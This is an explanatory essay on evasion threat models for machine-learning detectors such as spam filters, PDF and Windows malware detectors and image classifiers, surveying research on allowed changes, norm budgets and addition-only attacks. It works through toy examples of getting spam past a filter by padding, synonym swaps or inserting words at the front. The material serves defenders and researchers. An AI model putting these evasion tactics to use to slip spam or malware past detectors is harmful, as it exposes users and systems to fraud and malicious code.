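# Which input changes an evasion threat model should allow, and whether adding content is enough to fool a detector

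## Detectors, evasion and the set of allowed changes

Spam filters, antivirus programs and network intrusion monitors are detectors. A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input as malicious when the score reaches a threshold, often using a model trained on labelled examples. An attacker can try to change a malicious input until its score falls below the threshold. This attack is called evasion when the detector has already been trained. Two groups of researchers demonstrated evasion in 2004 against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Whether a detector resists evasion depends on which changes the attacker can make, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies those changes.

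### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the detector's threshold. Flagging a harmless input is a false positive, and failing to flag a malicious one is a miss. Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false positives. If τ is so low that every input reaches it, the detector has no misses but is useless, because it also flags every harmless input.

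A miss rate should be reported with its false positive rate. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested detectors of malicious PDF files and counted the misses at a false positive rate of 0.5%. On a mail server, even that rate would block 5,000 of every million legitimate messages. Security work needs both rates to be very low, and Vassilev and colleagues add that trying to achieve both makes models more susceptible to attack.

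Evasion changes only x and leaves s and τ as they are. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker controls some of the training data or its labels and so influences what the detector learns. For example, a spammer attempts evasion by padding a message with words from ordinary business mail, and poisoning by slipping misleading examples into the filter's training data. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the input that is supposed to pass.

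### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the model's assumptions about the attacker into goal, knowledge and capability.

Someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify a malicious program as benign, and gains nothing when it flags a benign one. A score just below the detection threshold is enough to evade the detector. But Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can then catch the program by lowering the threshold slightly, so their simulated attacker pushes the score as low as the permitted changes allow.

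An attacker's knowledge of the detector ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about it, including its learned parameters, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing of its workings but may be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts. Many cases fall in between. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) lists four things an attacker might or might not know: the training data, the features the detector computes, the learning algorithm and the final parameters.

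Keeping these details secret gives a detector only limited protection. An attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute detector, find an input that evades it, and then try that input on the target. Biggio and colleagues simulated this with substitutes trained on only 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number used for the target. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and could ask the target to label the 100 files. In the basic version of the attack, evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume that attackers know how the detector works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system may keep a key secret but should not rely on the secrecy of its design. A detector that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker who can make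 the same changes, but the reverse does not follow.

Capability covers the changes the attacker can make to the input. It determines whether an evading version of the input exists, while knowledge affects how easily the attacker can find one.

### The allowed set

The capability of an evasion attacker can take the form of a set. For each malicious input x, let A(x) be its allowed set, meaning all the versions of x that the threat model lets the attacker submit, x itself among them. Evasion succeeds on x if

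there is some x′ in A(x) with s(x′) < τ.

The set of allowed changes has several names in the literature. Demontis and colleagues write Φ(x) for the "space of possible modifications" of a sample. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a function that maps images to their valid perturbations. In every version, the set should exclude inputs that have lost their payload, the part or property that must survive for the attacker to gain anything, such as a readable sales pitch or working malicious code.

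Whether a detector counts as robust depends on which changes the threat model allows, including the budget, which is the limit on how much the attacker may change. Suppose a spam filter gives a message 3 points for the word "prize" and 2 for "transfer", subtracts 1 point for every "meeting", and flags anything that scores 3 or more. A fraudulent message with "prize" and "transfer" scores 5. If the attacker may add two words, the lowest score they can reach is 3, and the filter still catches the message. With three added words, the score can drop to 2 and the message passes.

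The PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues has the same structure with real files. Their detectors described a file by counting how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing an embedded object from a PDF is difficult without corrupting the file, but inserting new objects is rather easy, so the threat model allowed the counts to rise and never to fall. If x₀ is the original file's list of counts, the allowed set held every list x such that

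x ≥ x₀ in every keyword, and the total of the added keywords is at most d_max.

The budget d_max ranged from 0 to 50. At 0, the miss rate is that of an ordinary test on unmodified files. The linear detector scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts, and the attack got past it almost every time once it could add somewhere between 5 and 10 keywords. Reports that this detector "catches malicious PDFs" and that it "fails under attack" could therefore both be accurate, for different values of d_max.

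Enlarging the allowed set never makes evasion harder. If a larger set B(x) contains all of A(x), then any version in A(x) that evades the detector is also in B(x), and a detector that catches every version in B(x) also catches every version in A(x). Neither conclusion follows if the two sets only partly overlap.

At one extreme, A(x) contains only x. The detector has already flagged x, so no attack exists, and every detector, however poor, counts as perfectly robust. At the other extreme, A(x) contains every possible input, so the attacker can replace the malicious message with a cooking recipe. Under the formula, an attack then succeeds as long as the detector accepts at least one input, but the attacker has gained nothing and "evasion" no longer means anything. Jordan and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker without constraints may replace a given image with any other image.

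A useful threat model lies somewhere between the two. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call such a model "non-trivial", meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds under it. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. If a defender never fixed A(x), they can dismiss every successful attack as against the rules, and a critic can count any input as a refutation.

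Once the set of allowed changes is fixed, critics must also stay within it to show that a defence is broken. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence said to withstand changes to an image up to a total size of 1.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed pixel values. An attack that succeeds under a different limit, such as a cap on how far any single pixel may move, is worth publishing for what it shows about the defence's practical value, but it does not break the defence, which was claimed to resist only changes within the first limit.

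None of this determines where to draw the line between the extremes, and convenience is a poor guide. Much research on images allows only small numerical changes to the pixels. That limit is easy to state and compute with, but real attackers need not keep to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without using optimisation. Cropping can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a detector proven safe against small pixel changes could still fail against it.

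### What an evasion rate measures

Experiments usually summarise an attack in one number. The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malicious inputs that pass after the attack:

evasion rate = (detected inputs that pass once modified) ÷ (all malicious inputs detected before modification).

An attack's reported success rate depends on whether it includes files the detector already missed. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 malicious files before an attack, and the attack then gets 45 of the other 90 through. The evasion rate is 50%, but the miss rate is 55% because it also counts the 10 files missed before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts if the model had already misclassified the original input, so percentages from two papers may not measure the same thing.

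Evasion rates also depend on the target detector. MAB-Malware is a tool that modifies Windows programs until a detector stops flagging them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that its developers claim evasion rates of 74% to 97% against open-source machine-learning detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial antivirus products. It is hard to tell from these rates how well additions alone work, because the tool's modifications include appending harmless content, replacing instructions with equivalent ones and wiping the program's signature. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems in the physical world, states that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be directly compared across different ones.

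There is also a gap between the attacks a researcher finds and the attacks that exist. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026), a paper on detecting new malware families from very few samples, considers all variants of a malicious program that preserve its function, and the subset of these that the detector labels as benign. That subset may be empty, because the detector may flag every variant that still works. No search would then find a variant that evades it. An attacker who could only add words to the fraudulent message could not evade the invented spam filter if it gave "meeting" zero weight and no other word a negative weight, because the message would always score at least 5.

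Rullo shows that a detector can have an empty evading subset, but not that this happens often or in any detector worth deploying. A detector that flags everything also has an empty evading subset, so the property is valuable only if the detector also has a low false positive rate.

Rullo also argues that when evading variants do exist, no fixed number of search steps is enough to find one for every program, detector and attack method. In principle, a budget can weaken this conclusion, since it may make the allowed set finite, and an exhaustive check would then find any evading variant. In practice, the check is infeasible because even a budget of 50 additions spread over 100 keywords allows about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations.

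A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the allowed set contains no evading version. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues first ran a search that repeatedly changed the keyword counts in whatever direction lowered the score fastest. Against neural networks it mostly stalled after a few steps, because the score was almost flat around many malicious files, and the networks looked much more robust than the other detectors. They then added a term that drew the search towards the keyword counts of known legitimate files. The search now evaded the networks far more often, although the limits on the attacker had not changed. The networks had looked robust in the first results because the search was weak. In general, the evasion rate that an experiment reports is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which an evading version exists. Ruling out such versions requires a certificate,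 which is a proof that nothing in the allowed set A(x) changes the detector's decision on x.

The attacker in that experiment had to keep everything in the original file, which looks like a severe restriction. Many detectors face attackers in a similar position, who can easily insert something harmless but would put the payload at risk by removing or rewriting the original. If an attacker may only add to an input, can evasion still succeed, and in which domains?

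## What the attacker has to keep: appearance, content or function

Whether adding content is an easy way to evade a detector depends on what the attacker has to keep. If an offer only has to stay readable, a spammer can easily add a thousand harmless words below it. If the message also has to look the same, even ten extra words are too many. Gilmer and colleagues sort threat models by such requirements into five "action spaces". They argue that most research on defences has used rules closest to the action space least connected to real attacks.

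### Five action spaces

| Action space | Starting input | What the attacker must achieve | Who looks at the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | Nobody can tell the result from the original | Someone who could compare the two | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The specific content survives | Someone who wants or recognises that content | Pirated boxing match |
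| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The result passes for a genuine input | Someone on guard who has no original to compare | Disguise at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The result carries a payload of the right kind | A recipient, or nobody | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | The detector makes the desired error | Nobody who matters to the attack | Stolen phone with face unlock |

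A "given" starting input is a random example of the data the detector normally sees. An attacker who must preserve its content can change it as visibly as they like. For example, someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a particular woman needs her to remain recognisable, but has no reason to hide that they cropped or recoloured the pictures. An attacker under a content constraint has even more freedom. If they need to get a picture of a cat past the detector, they can use a picture of any cat. Gilmer and colleagues note that earlier spam research had already distinguished spammers who want to get any message through from those who want to get a particular message through.

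The presence of an observer can change the attacker's action space even when the detector stays the same. Suppose several people are on a list of faces banned from a building, and they want to get any one member of the group past its cameras. If guards watch the entrance, the attack has to be non-suspicious. The group can choose which member goes and what disguise to wear, as long as the guards see a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Without guards, the attack is unconstrained, and a rubber mask is as good as careful make-up.

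Some of these requirements are strictly tighter than others. A change that nobody can detect also preserves the content, and an input that keeps its specific content still carries a payload of the right kind. A detector that catches every input carrying such a payload therefore also stops the two attackers who start from a given malicious input. The requirement that an input look non-suspicious doesn't fit into this order, because a forwarded recipe raises no suspicion but carries no payload, while a garish advertisement for pills carries its payload and looks like spam.

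### A boxing match, a malicious program and a padded message

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade a system that compares streams with copyrighted broadcasts. The starting input is fixed because the audience wants that particular match. But the viewers are on the attacker's side, so they put up with cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates commonly use such large, obvious transformations. The allowed set therefore includes any version that viewers would still enjoy, even if almost every pixel differs from the broadcast.

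With malware, the attacker has to keep the payload, which is what the program does when a computer runs it. How the file looks to a person doesn't matter, so the attacker can rewrite an existing program or start from nothing, and the result need not resemble any earlier file. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it. They note that an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to alter.

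The padded spam message is harder to classify. It fails the test of indistinguishability, because anyone who compared it with the unpadded version would see the difference at once, but the recipient never sees the unpadded version. A wary recipient might still find a thousand stray words odd, in which case the message also fails as a non-suspicious input. It easily meets a content constraint, because the recipient can read the offer before reaching the padding. The position of the words matters more than their number. The same thousand words scattered through the offer could make it unreadable, but a simple cap on added words would allow both messages or neither.

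An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary malicious inputs and hopes the detector misses one. If a filter misses 3% of spam and its misses are independent, a spammer who sends 100 different messages gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Many published defences raise the error rate on unmodified inputs, which makes this attack easier.

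### The official wording

The closest thing to an official US definition of evasion is in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues. It defines evasion as modifying test samples into adversarial examples, which are similar to the originals, for instance by some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Elsewhere, it describes the modified samples as misclassified "while often remaining stealthy and imperceptible to humans".

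The word "often" means that invisibility is common in evasion but not required. The definition does require similarity to an original, however, which suits pixel changes better than spam. Some spammers compose an image from scratch to carry their advertisement past the filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. The padded message has an original but is similar to it only if "similar" is read loosely. Neither passage mentions a payload.

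NIST also lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the test data, the model's parameters and the source code. The fifth is query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs and see the model's answers. The sixth, "label limit", concerns whether the attacker controls the labels of training examples. Evasion requires control of test data, and black-box evasion also uses query access. These categories identify what the attacker can reach but not which changes they can make, so a defender still has to specify an allowed set. Control of test data, for example, covers both an invisible adjustment to a photograph and a virus written from scratch.

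### The case against limits on distance

Researchers have usually filled that gap with a limit on distance. Write δ for the list of changes to an image's pixel values. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance √(Σδᵢ²), and L0 is the number of changed pixels. For a chosen norm and a budget ε, the allowed set is

A(x) = all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

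This set is called a norm ball around x. The argument that such limits rarely match a real attacker has five premises:

1. A robustness test informs a defender about security only if its allowed set resembles what real attackers can and would submit.
2. The usual reason for a small norm limit is that people must not notice the change.
3. Real attackers rarely need to keep people from noticing a change.
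4. Even when they do, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice.
5. Real attackers can often choose their starting input, whereas a norm ball surrounds an input that the attacker did not choose.

If these hold, robustness within a small norm ball is weak evidence of security.

The claim that attackers rarely need invisible changes rests on a search by Gilmer and colleagues. They surveyed well over fifty papers that used the standard norm rules, and looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes. They found no compelling example. The most common motivating story was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, and the cars must cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker who subtly alters a licence plate to fool a traffic camera may still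 be caught if a person reviews the photograph, so a spray that overexposes the plate works better. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a realistic case may yet turn up. They also grant that subtlety can help an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or repeat it for longer, but an attacker who doesn't need subtlety will use a visible change when a subtle one fails.

Lp distance does not reliably match how different two images look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference but is a large change in every Lp norm. Images at the same L2 distance from a reference picture can look nearly identical to it or badly damaged.

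Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker must preserve only the content. They attacked a well-known defence for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The defence was designed to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at the time nobody had broken it within that limit. The researchers left the digit and a narrow margin around it alone and changed the background freely. The defended model got every image wrong. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the image at a random position and angle, which left the digit readable to a person. This required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

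A larger ε would not have fixed the defence, because the images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals in every norm that a ball large enough to contain them would also have contained images of other digits.

Researchers still use norm budgets despite this criticism. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) call the norm budget "self-imposed" and acknowledge a growing controversy over whether norms are meaningful, in vision and in other domains. They still measured 576 attacks under L0, L2 and L∞ limits, because attacks had broadly converged on those three.

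### What a norm ball can still test

One argument for norm limits treats them as a minimum test: a detector that fails inside the ball also fails against any real attacker whose allowed set contains the ball. Passing proves much less, since the MNIST defence passed the small test and failed the larger one. The argument also assumes that the real allowed set contains the ball. This is plausible for digital images when ε is small, but it can be false for numerical descriptions of programs, because some points in the ball may not describe any working program.

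Norm limits are also easier to measure than the alternatives their critics propose. If ε is small enough, every image in the ball has the same label as the image at its centre, so researchers can score thousands of modified images without having people label them. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can decide whether a change has preserved an image's content. They suggest choosing several families of content-preserving changes, keeping some of them out of training, and testing the detector on those. Measuring robustness within a norm limit is still difficult, however. Checking whether x + δ lies in the ball is trivial, but finding the worst input in the ball is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), and by 2018 later attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported.

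Finally, errors inside the ball still matter. Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that errors found by optimisation are worth removing if possible, though they would class that work as machine learning, not security. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, goes further in a section recording his disagreement with the others. He argues that for security, the total volume of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Errors within small norm balls can have all of these properties.

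Removing them may cause the defended model to make more errors on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow would decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile by estimating how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces one such comparison, in which a defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers who followed the assumed rules supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. That figure applies to one pair of models, but any defender who uses the method must state how common the assumed attacker is. On balance, the replies justify using norm balls for research and to expose fragile detectors, but they don't justify treating a good score inside the ball as evidence of security.

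### When the ball contains a different class

A norm limit can also be so generous that some images within it belong to a different class from the original, which makes the original's label wrong for them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a model too sensitive when its output changes but the true class does not, and too invariant when the true class changes, as people judge it, but the output does not. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models trained to ignore such changes still classify it as a 3.

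Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. If the budget ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains an input of another class, and a model that gives one answer throughout the ball must get that input wrong. Reducing ε below ε*(x) avoids this, but when the norm does not match human judgement, the smaller ball leaves out some inputs of the same class as x, and the model may be too sensitive to them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this defect is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because a program with such a measure could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example.

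Tramèr and colleagues tested how often altering an MNIST image within published norm limits changes the digit people see. They asked 40 people to label the altered images and counted a class as changed when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, an automated method changed the class of 37 out of 100 images. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand, 88% changed class.

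They then gave the images to a model certified for that limit. The certificate guarantees that, for at least 87% of the test images, the model keeps the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people no longer consider that label right.

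The defence itself, not just the difficulty of the images, seems to have caused many of the errors. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images whose class had changed, while one of the defended models agreed on 8%. The hand-edited set is small, and MNIST is an unusually simple task. The researchers chose it because no other image task yet had models that could withstand large norm balls.

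Too much invariance in a malware or spam detector causes false positives. Suppose a filter is certified to flag the fraudulent message "Send your card number to this address" even after an attacker adds any one word. Adding "Never" at the front produces a warning that a bank might send, but the filter will still flag it. An addition can also destroy the payload, because one extra word can reverse what a message asks for even though all the original words are still there.

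### Does a numerical bound keep malware working?

Malware researchers also use norm limits, although a change to a program's bytes doesn't have to escape human notice. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) test a defence for a detector of malicious Windows programs. They bound the attacker's changes by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and state that ε "is chosen to preserve malware functionality". However, their δ changes a list of 2,381 numbers that summarise the program, rather than changing the program directly. These numbers describe features such as how often each byte value occurs, how many sections the file has and which libraries it imports.

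No value of ε, the limit on how far a program's feature values may move, can separate changes that keep the program working from changes that break it. One wrong byte in an instruction can stop a program from working while barely changing its byte frequencies. Adding a large block of unused data to the end of the file can change those frequencies a lot without affecting how the program runs. Some lists of feature values within the limit also match no possible file, such as a list that gives a program 4.3 sections.

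Chaudhary and Doppalpudi offer separate evidence on functionality. They ran attacks designed to respect the Windows program format and applied four validity checks, with pass rates between 87.3% and 96.1%. Their combined pass rate of 92.4% is the average of the four, but the share of samples that passed every check cannot exceed 87.3%. The checks cover properties such as file structure and the table of imported functions, and the paper reports no test that ran the altered programs. A file can pass all four checks and do nothing harmful, so the reported 24.9% success rate for "functionality-preserving" attacks applies to well-formed files that may not be working malware.

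Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, also alter 2,381 features, after putting them on a common scale, but their stated aim is only to measure how sensitive a detector and the monitor that watches its outputs for drift over time are to feature changes. With a limit of 0.005 per feature, 3.10% of the malware samples passed as benign, and with a limit of 0.1, 72.04% did. These are shares of all malware samples, including any that the detector missed before the attack. The share was also 3.10% at a limit of 0.0005, which suggests that the detector would have missed most of those samples without an attack.

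The experiment shows that the detector's decisions are fragile. It does not show that 72% of the malware could evade it, because Acharya and Zhang did not build a program from any of the altered lists. The share that could evade it might be lower, since many of the lists may not describe a working program, or higher, since a malware author has no reason to keep every feature within 0.1 of its old value.

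Researchers can show that a payload survives by running the modified program and observing what it does, or by allowing only changes known to leave its function intact. Biggio and colleagues used the second method with their PDF files. They protected the payload by banning removal, and their numerical budget only limited how much the attacker could insert.

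## Adding, deleting and editing, in the input and in its features

Biggio and colleagues let their attacker insert objects into a PDF file but not remove any. Such a rule assumes a clear line between adding and removing, which depends on what counts as one piece of the input. It also matters whether the rule applies to the input or to the features the detector computes from it, because adding something to a message can lower a feature's value.

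### Three changes and the order they create

An input is a sequence of pieces, such as the words of a message or the bytes of a file. An addition inserts pieces anywhere and keeps all the original pieces in order. A deletion removes pieces. An edit replaces pieces, so it is the same as a deletion followed by an addition in the same place. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) use the same three categories in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper about attacks on real objects such as programs. They treat obfuscation, which rewrites a program to disguise it, as a special case of editing.

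The same change can be an addition at one scale and an edit at another. A spammer who types a full stop into the middle of "pills" has only added a character, but a filter that splits messages into words now extracts something else in place of "pills". A threat model that allows additions therefore has to specify the unit being added, such as characters or words.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses an order relation to describe which inputs an attacker can reach. Let M be the set of changes that the threat model allows. An input x precedes x′, written x ≼ x′, if some series of changes from M turns x into x′. Without a budget, the allowed set A(x) is the set of all inputs that x precedes. Every input precedes itself, because the attacker may leave it unchanged. If x precedes y and y precedes z, then x precedes z, because the attacker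 can make one series of changes after the other. Some pairs of inputs may be unrelated, meaning that no series of allowed changes turns either one into the other.

An attacker who can only add words can turn the message "pills discount" into "pills discount meeting" but cannot turn it back. Additions also cannot turn "pills discount" into "pills click" or the reverse, although they can turn either into "pills discount click". Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, write the addition-only rule for Android apps as E(z) ⊆ E(T(z)), where z is the app, T is the attacker's change and E extracts a set of features such as permissions and function calls. This means that every feature extracted from the original app must still be present after the change. They acknowledge that attackers can also remove and obfuscate code, but leave those changes out of their threat model.

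If the attacker can undo every change, then x ≼ x′ always implies x′ ≼ x. The relation becomes an equivalence, which sorts the inputs into separate classes. An attacker can turn any member of a class into any other member but can never leave the class. Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no series of allowed changes turns a flagged input into one that passes:

if x ≼ x′ and s(x) ≥ τ, then s(x′) ≥ τ.

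A robust detector must give the same verdict to every member of an equivalence class. If an attacker may add and delete any words without limit, they can turn any message into any other, so all messages form a single class. This is the extreme case in which the allowed set contains every possible input. A threat model that allows deletion can avoid it only by limiting how much the attacker may change or by requiring the attacker to keep a payload.

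Smaller classes are more useful. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that identify who wrote a piece of source code. To hide an author's style, an attacker can replace a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, or 0 with "false", any number of times without changing what the program does. The defence converts every program to a normal form, which is one chosen member of its class, before both training and classification. All members of a class then get the same answer because the classifier receives the same text for each. The paper reports that this improved accuracy on attacked programs by up to 70% over undefended models.

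A classifier that gives every input in a class the same label loses accuracy wherever the class contains inputs with different true labels. If 90 malicious programs and 10 harmless ones share a class, the best single label is wrong for the 10 harmless ones. Wang and colleagues observe that allowing one more transformation can never raise the best accuracy such a classifier can reach. The new transformation lowers that accuracy if it joins two classes whose most common labels differ.

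Wang and colleagues also define robustness more strictly than Gimenez and colleagues, forbidding label changes in both directions. That definition is unworkable for additions. An attacker can extend any two messages into the same longer message by adding the second to the end of the first or the first to the front of the second. Both messages would need the same label as the longer one, so every message would need the same label. The one-sided definition avoids this because it allows a harmless message to become flagged when someone adds spam to it. Under this definition, a filter that flags every message containing "pills" is robust to added words and still lets other messages through.

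### What each change costs

The order relation shows which inputs the attacker can reach but not how much the attacker loses on the way. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measure that loss from a base instance, the input the attacker would use if there were no detector. For a spammer, this is the message with the best sales pitch. They define a linear cost function:

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

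Here bᵢ is the value of feature i in the base instance, xᵢ is its value in the altered version, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. Lowd and Meek expect changing the product's name to have a higher cost than changing most other words, because a message without it is less effective at selling the product. In their simpler "uniform" cost function, every aᵢ is 1, so for features that are either present or absent, the cost is the number of changed features. Their "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest cost of any altered version that the detector passes.

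A budget defines the allowed set as the changes whose total cost, under the cost function, stays within a limit. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) models an attacker who looks for the lowest-cost version of a message that passes the detector, and keeps the original if that version's cost exceeds a limit B. It also models an attacker with no fixed limit, who weighs the cost of further changes against a score further below the threshold. This second attacker may keep changing a message that already passes, which the first has no reason to do.

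The absolute value in the linear cost function assigns the same cost to a unit of increase as to a unit of decrease. This does no harm when a feature records only whether a word is present, because the base message determines whether the attacker can add the word or delete it. It matters for counts, which the attacker might raise or lower. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, whereas removing certain imports, the outside functions that a program relies on, requires its source code. Criminals who rent malware as a service may not have that code. A realistic cost function for such files would assign a higher cost to decreases than to increases.

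### A filter with eight words, and a ninth

Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total reaches 1.0. The words "pills", "discount" and "click" have weights of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Five words from ordinary business mail have negative weights: "regards" −0.5, "meeting" −0.4, "thanks" −0.4, "minutes" −0.3 and "attached" −0.3. A spammer wants to send "pills discount click", and the message must still name the product.

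| Change to the message | Number of changes | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 | Flagged |
| Add all five business words | 5 | 0.9 | Passes |
| Delete "discount" and "click" | 2 | 1.4 | Flagged |
| Replace "pills" with "tablets" (weight 0.2), delete "discount" | 2 | 0.7 | Passes |
| Delete "discount" and "click", add "regards" | 3 | 0.9 | Passes |

Adding words barely gets the message past the filter. The four most useful words lower the score to 1.2, which is still above the threshold, so the filter is robust on this message against an attacker who may add four of these words, once each. Deletions alone fail because "pills" scores above the threshold by itself. Changing "pills" to "tablets" needs the fewest changes because the filter gives "tablets" a much lower weight, although a customer would understand it as the same product.

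The attack with the fewest changes does not always have the lowest cost. Under a uniform linear cost, changing "pills" to "tablets" counts as two feature changes, one deletion and one addition. Deleting "discount" is a third, so this attack costs 3, while the five additions cost 5. But if deleting a word costs d, because it weakens the pitch, and adding one still costs 1, the edit and deletion together cost 2d + 1. When d is greater than 2, this is more than 5, and the spammer does better to add five words and leave the pitch alone.

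That calculation assigns the full cost of losing "pills", although the message still names the product. Li and Vorobeychik criticise the usual distance-based costs for this reason, and propose a cost function that accounts for equivalent features, such as synonyms. If the swap to "tablets" costs only 1, the spammer can combine it with adding "regards" and "meeting", which lowers the score to 0.7 at a total cost of 3, regardless of the cost of deletion. This spammer's best attack combines an edit with additions, so a threat model that allows only one of the two would overstate the cost of evasion.

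### When adding to the input lowers a feature

The filter in this example records only whether each word in its vocabulary appears in the message. Pierazzi and colleagues separate the problem space, which contains real objects such as messages and programs, from the feature space, which contains the numerical descriptions the detector computes from them. A feature mapping φ converts each object x to its description φ(x). The attacker changes x, but the detector's score depends only on φ(x).

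When each feature records whether a word is present, adding words to the message can change a feature from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Additions can therefore lower the score only because some words have negative weights. Adding three words of weight zero would leave the score at 2.8.

Now suppose the filter divides the total by the number of words and flags an average of 0.5 or more. The original message averages 2.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.93. Adding three words of weight zero lowers the average to 2.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.47, and the message passes. The spammer doesn't need to know which words the filter associates with honest mail, since any three neutral words will do. An addition in the problem space has caused a decrease in the feature space, where the share of the message made up by "pills" has dropped from a third to a sixth.

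Histograms have the same weakness. Gimenez and colleagues discuss EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows programs that includes a histogram of the bytes in a program's readable text. An attacker may find it hard to remove existing text but can easily add text made of other bytes, which lowers each original byte's share of the total.

A limit on how much of the input a detector processes can have an even larger effect. If the toy filter scored only the first three words, adding three neutral words at the front would reduce the score from 2.8 to 0, while adding them at the end would not change it. An addition-only threat model for such a detector has to specify where the attacker may insert content as well as how much.

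| Change to the input | What the features record | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known word | Whether each word is present | One feature rises, unless the word was already there |
| Add any new word | Each word's share of the message | The shares of the original words fall |
| Add words at the front | The first few words | Original words can drop out |
| Replace a known word with an unknown one | Whether each known word is present | One feature falls and none rises |
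| Replace a function call with an equivalent one | The combined number of both calls | Nothing changes |

Many detectors use a vocabulary fixed during training, so adding a string from outside that vocabulary has no effect on them. In a collection of Android apps that Herzog and colleagues used, a vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered a median of only 27% of an app's strings in the period after training. Replacing a suspicious string with an unknown one changes such a detector's features in the same way as deleting it.

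The function-call example comes from Gimenez and colleagues. Windows offers several functions for creating a file, and an attacker might replace a call to one with a call to another. If the detector counts each function separately, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. A feature that counts calls to both functions together doesn't change, so merging the two counts makes this edit harmless, although the attacker can still make it. Wang and colleagues use normal forms in much the same way.

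### Getting from features back to a real object

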